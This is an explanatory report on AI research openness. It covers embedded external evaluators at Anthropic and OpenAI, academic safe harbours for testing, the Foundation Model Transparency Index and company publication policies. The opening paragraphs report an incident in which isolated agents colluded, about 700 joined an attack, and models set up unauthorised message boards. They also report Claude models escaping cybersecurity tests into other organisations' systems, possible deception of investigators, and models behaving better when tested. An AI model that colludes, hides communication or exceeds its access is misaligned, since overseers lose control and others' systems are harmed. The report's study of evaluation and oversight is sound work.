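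The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. They also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the incident. METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled them.

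METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The report identifies some omissions and states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because readers would at least know if the researchers objected. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

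OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Other developers could have used that information to check their own agents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models also escaped cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems, and that METR is investigating this too.

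### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside their control. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to accept embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

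Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model shortly before release isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before then. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wanted to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this argument, but the July incident supports it.

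The companies soon disagreed with evaluators over publication. Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

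Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Removing confidential information can be a problem because a fact about how a model was trained can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

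Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, so it may still widen access.

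| Arrangement | Access | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site, transcripts and interviews | No fee, free API credits | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Similar to an employee's | METR's policy is to take no fee | METR publishes its results |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Similar access promised | Anthropic pays | Anthropic can approve reports by new evaluators |
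| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Apparently less than an employee's | METR's policy is to take no fee | OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Accenture's independence is the most doubtful. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and evaluators have argued in an open letter against such significant commercial ties. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but a damaging report could hurt sales it shares in. METR has less to gain financially, though it too needs the companies to keep giving it access.

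Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious. A contract could reduce the problem by stating what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission.

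Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators test them and report publicly on what they find. A company might claim, for instance, that its monitoring covers every agent with internet access. Evaluators would have a clear task, but a company could still avoid making claims about its weakest points. By December, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed its first contracts, but no law required either company to continue.

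### Where universities stand

None of the evaluators Anthropic has named is a university. Many academics have the necessary skills and no commercial ties to the developers. But the work requires people who can move into a company at short notice, and computing that few departments can afford. METR's credits for six days were worth about half the largest nine-month Genesis award. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's report that the problem is partly who will pay for this work.

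Most academics therefore test closed models from outside, as ordinary customers. A company's terms of use may forbid the tests they need. A researcher who tries to make a model produce harmful material can lose her account, and may fear being sued under laws against hacking or breaking copyright protection. Felstead's remedies wouldn't help her, because they deal with agreements between competitors.

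In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test AI systems, which they called safe harbours. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Under the technical one, companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts, and universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support. Because the proposal relied on voluntary promises, a company could exclude tests it disliked. Legislation would be firmer, but it would have to define good faith in a way that stops criminals from claiming to be researchers after being caught.

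In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a narrower protection, an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. It recommended against the exemption, largely because researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts and not from that law. The promise about accounts is therefore at least as important as the one about lawsuits.

Neither promise would give academics everything METR had. OpenAI's filters initially interfered with METR's analysis, so the company had to provide GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters. A university team studying the same kind of behaviour would need a similar exception and would still not have the transcripts. The GPT-2 agreements of 2019 are a better template for that work because they let academics study a model before its release.

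## What studies of many projects show about openness and safety

The GPT-2 agreements are a single case, so they can't show how often companies allow such research or whether companies with partners publish more than those without. Researchers have looked for wider patterns by interviewing developers from many projects, scoring companies on what they disclose, and counting papers.

### Fourteen open projects

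Linåker and colleagues sort the work on an open language model into six areas: the model itself, data, software, evaluation, compute, and community work such as documentation. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, who found some of these areas much easier to share than others.

Data and evaluation work is the easiest for outsiders to join, because a fluent speaker can label sentences or check test questions without knowing how to train a model. AI Singapore, for instance, works with Google Research to collect and transcribe speech in Southeast Asian languages. Software takes more skill, but a contribution can be small. For example, Ai2's staff found a bug in how PyTorch shuffled numbers and reported it to the PyTorch team.

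Few outsiders can help with the main training run. A developer at SpeakLeash, a Polish nonprofit, said its internal team does most of the training because hardly anyone else in Poland has the expertise. Some companies also keep their training methods secret. A partner who joins late can force a project to change its experiments and budget, so developers have to settle most collaborations early.

The need for compute reinforces this, because no volunteer can supply the chips for a large training run. The projects got them through agreements with public supercomputing centres, research credits from companies, or partnerships with suppliers. Adapting a finished model takes far less compute, which helps explain why more people take part after release.

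But that participation is often brief. Linåker and colleagues review earlier research which found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads, and that users gather around a new model and soon leave for the next one. Most developers who publish their weights therefore can't count on outsiders to maintain or test the model.

The sample has two weaknesses. The researchers started from the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria, noticed that community projects were missing, and then recruited most of the interviewees from projects they already knew. More seriously, every project had released its weights, so the sample could not include a partnership that collapsed in an argument over publication, or a project like the five drug companies' version of OpenFold3. The interviews show how open projects divide their work, but not whether collaboration makes a project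 more likely to be open.

### What the transparency index scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 companies, including both open and closed developers, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute; 30 concern the model and its release, including safety tests; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

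A company earns a point for disclosing information, whatever that information shows, so a developer that publishes an alarming risk assessment scores higher than one that publishes nothing.

The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. They earned only 15% of the points for describing their training data and 26% for describing their compute. Four of them (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

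One scoring rule complicates the study of partnerships. A company generally still gets the point for information that a contract forbids it to disclose, provided it is clear about the restriction. A cloud provider could therefore insist on secrecy about a training run's electricity use without lowering its partner's score.

### Why the average fell

The average index score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of that fall came from changes to the index itself.

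Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They altered 36, making several stricter, and wrote 55 new ones. For example, a company could previously get credit for describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

The companies changed too. Nine appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
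|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, which lowered the overall average.

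The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers completed six reports themselves from public documents, and these scored around half as much as the companies' own. This may be partly because companies can reveal new information in their own reports, but the companies that declined may also be more secretive. They averaged 3.5 points on six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights, compared with 4.6 for the companies that submitted their own reports.

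Mistral's fall in score shows how hard the causes are to separate. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the model being scored changed from Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, to the closed Medium 3.

Some of the 17-point decline is real, because several important developers clearly became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. However, the decline exaggerates how much more secretive the industry as a whole became.

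### Do open weights or partnerships go with more disclosure?

The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. Without IBM, the open group's average drops to 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released their weights but disclosed little about how they had made them. Writer, a company that kept its weights private, scored 72.

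Comparing members of the Frontier Model Forum with non-members is the closest the index allows to a test of collaboration. The five members it scored averaged 38, and the eight other companies averaged 42. Leaving out IBM again reverses the order, with the remaining non-members averaging 35. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024, the month the second edition came out. Amazon's score then fell by 2 points and Meta's by 29, so joining can hardly explain the difference between them.

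Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. The forum has given its members a common method for counting training compute. Google endorsed the method in its report but declined to publish its own figure.

The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index excludes universities and nonprofits, and so leaves out most of the joint projects that published the most. BigCode, the collaboration that followed BigScience, had the highest score in 2024, with 85 out of 100. Scoring Apertus, OLMo and OpenFold3 on the same 100 indicators as the companies would show more about collaboration than comparing members of one industry body with everyone else.

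### When a company reviews its researchers' papers

The index mostly concerns finished models, but a company can also withhold the ideas behind them. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

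DeepMind introduced a six-month wait before publishing papers on generative AI that it considered "strategic", and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-2 on it.

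Some of the claims bear directly on safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If so, the review blocked the publication of findings that users of both companies' models would want to know.

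DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and gave other developers time to fix flaws before publishing them.

All these accounts come from one newspaper investigation, so having several of them doesn't make the investigation more reliable. Accounts from seven scientists are enough to make the reports of new rules credible, but they don't show how many papers DeepMind delayed or dropped. The company could show this by publishing how many papers its staff submitted for review each year, how many it approved, and the median wait.

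Such rules also affect university partners. A doctoral student who writes a paper with a DeepMind researcher may have to wait for the company's approval, and another group could publish the same idea during a six-month delay.

### Joint papers and moves to industry

Nur Ahmed of MIT and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of papers at the leading AI conferences had at least one company author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. These figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current levels.

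These figures also don't measure partnership. A paper by ten Google employees counts towards the 38% as much as one by nine professors and an engineer. When a professor takes a job at a company and keeps writing with former students, the number of joint papers can rise even though the university has lost a member of staff. A better count would separate company-only papers from joint ones and track where each author worked before.

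Even that count would include only the papers that companies let their staff publish. If a company became stricter about publishing joint work, the papers it did release would still look open. Researchers would need a list of all the projects that began, including those that never led to a paper. Stanford HAI's count of notable models has a similar gap, because it can't include joint models that the partners kept secret.

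### Who writes safety research, and who reads it

Companies have their own priorities in safety research. In 2024 Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They found few or none on some subjects, including the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The attack on Hugging Face showed how serious those risks are. University researchers could fill such gaps, though they would need access to large numbers of capable agents.

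Safety researchers are also largely separate from AI ethics researchers, who study subjects such as bias, fairness and the treatment of workers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. It used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to rate how directly each paper discusses the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The model had the full text of all but 19 papers.

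| How the paper treats the other field | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Little or no discussion | 3,373 |
| Places the two fields side by side | 72 |
| Combines them on a shared problem | 59 |
| Mainly attacks the other field | 32 |

The first row covers 95.4% of the rated papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, and safety papers were somewhat more likely to combine the two.

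The separation between ethics and safety research affects work on openness. Researchers in both fields worry about open-weight models, but ethics papers tend to focus on who is accountable for the harm a model causes, while safety papers mostly cover how someone could misuse it. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to address both questions. The fields overlap most often in work on human values, where a researcher might use a safety method to train a model and an ethical argument to decide whose values it should follow. None of the 59 papers that combine the fields covers resistance to attacks, while about a fifth of the papers in the first row do.

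Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the first group "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other field. Their ratings can't show that the omission is deliberate, because someone writing about how a robot responds to sensor noise may have had no reason to mention fairness.

The count of 163 papers in the smaller groups is also uncertain. The two researchers checked every paper that the language model first placed in one of those groups, but only 100 of those it placed in the large one. Even if all 100 were placed correctly, up to about 3% of the large group, or roughly 100 papers, could be in the wrong group. The researchers also changed some of their ratings after reading the model's reasons, so their final agreement with the model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgements would be.

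Still, no plausible correction would raise 5% to a majority. The more important limit is that the published comparison sorts papers by subject, not by employer, so it can't show whether academics who write with companies are more or less likely to draw on both fields.

### Why more papers may not mean safer systems

A count of safety papers measures how much research was published, which may differ from how much safety improved. The count includes methods that may not work on larger models or that developers may never use, and it leaves out serious faults that engineers fix without writing about them.

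The number of safety papers can rise because systems have become more dangerous. If a new model starts deceiving its users, for example, dozens of groups may write about it. Companies can also publish a great deal of safety research and still lose control of their agents, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

Tests of the systems themselves are better evidence. The retraining experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, are stronger evidence of whether filtering works than the number of papers recommending it. The equivalent for a company's models would be an outside body running the same tests on every version, keeping some tests secret so that developers can't train for them, and publishing all the results.

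### Value, danger, cost or collaboration?

If a study found that the companies with the most partners published the least, the partners might have made them secretive, or the quality of the companies' models might explain both. Companies with the best models would attract the most partners and also have the most to lose by explaining how they built them.

The index contains some evidence for this second explanation. IBM and Writer, its two highest scorers, spent little on their models. IBM spent about $10 million on one of its Granite models, and Writer spent $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues report that developers are most secretive about compute for the models thought to have used the most. IBM and Writer also sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask what a model was trained on before they buy. These factors don't depend on whether a company has research partners.

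Safety concerns explain some kinds of secrecy better than others. A company could reasonably worry that details of a model's design would help attackers, but a figure for water use seems less likely to. Yet ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main information about the environmental impact of building their models. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property as reasons for withholding information on 27 indicators. Google withheld its compute figures, saying they could help competitors and "bad actors". Copyright lawsuits are another reason to keep training data secret.

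The timing of publication could help show whether a company withheld research for commercial or safety reasons. A training method loses commercial value once competitors have something better, but instructions that help people make a weapon stay dangerous. If a company publishes the details of its old models, it was probably withholding them to protect its lead. DeepMind's six-month embargo fits that explanation, since few dangerous findings would become safe in half a year.

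To isolate the effect of collaboration, a funder would have to vary it while keeping the projects otherwise alike. NAIRR could do this because it offers both companies' cloud services and time on public supercomputers. It could take applicants whose work would run equally well on either and assign them by lottery to supercomputer time, cloud credits, or cloud credits plus a company researcher as a partner. With enough projects, the three groups would be about equally valuable, dangerous and costly on average. If the group with company partners later published fewer datasets, models or negative results than the group with only cloud credits, the partners would be the likely reason.

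Nobody could run that lottery with frontier models, because they are too few and too expensive. The next best option is to compare models that a company built alone with models it built with others, matched by compute, release date and assessed danger. For example, Evo 2, which Nvidia helped build, could be compared with a biology model that Nvidia trained by itself. This evidence would be weaker, because companies choose which projects to share and probably keep the most valuable ones to themselves.

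The effect on safety needs a separate comparison. Embedded evaluators started work at Anthropic before OpenAI signed its first contracts, and other developers have no embedded evaluators, so researchers could compare the companies' records before and after evaluators arrived. The number of reported incidents would be a misleading measure because it could rise even as systems became safer, since evaluators may uncover incidents that a company would otherwise have missed or kept quiet. Results from an unchanged set of outside tests would avoid that problem.
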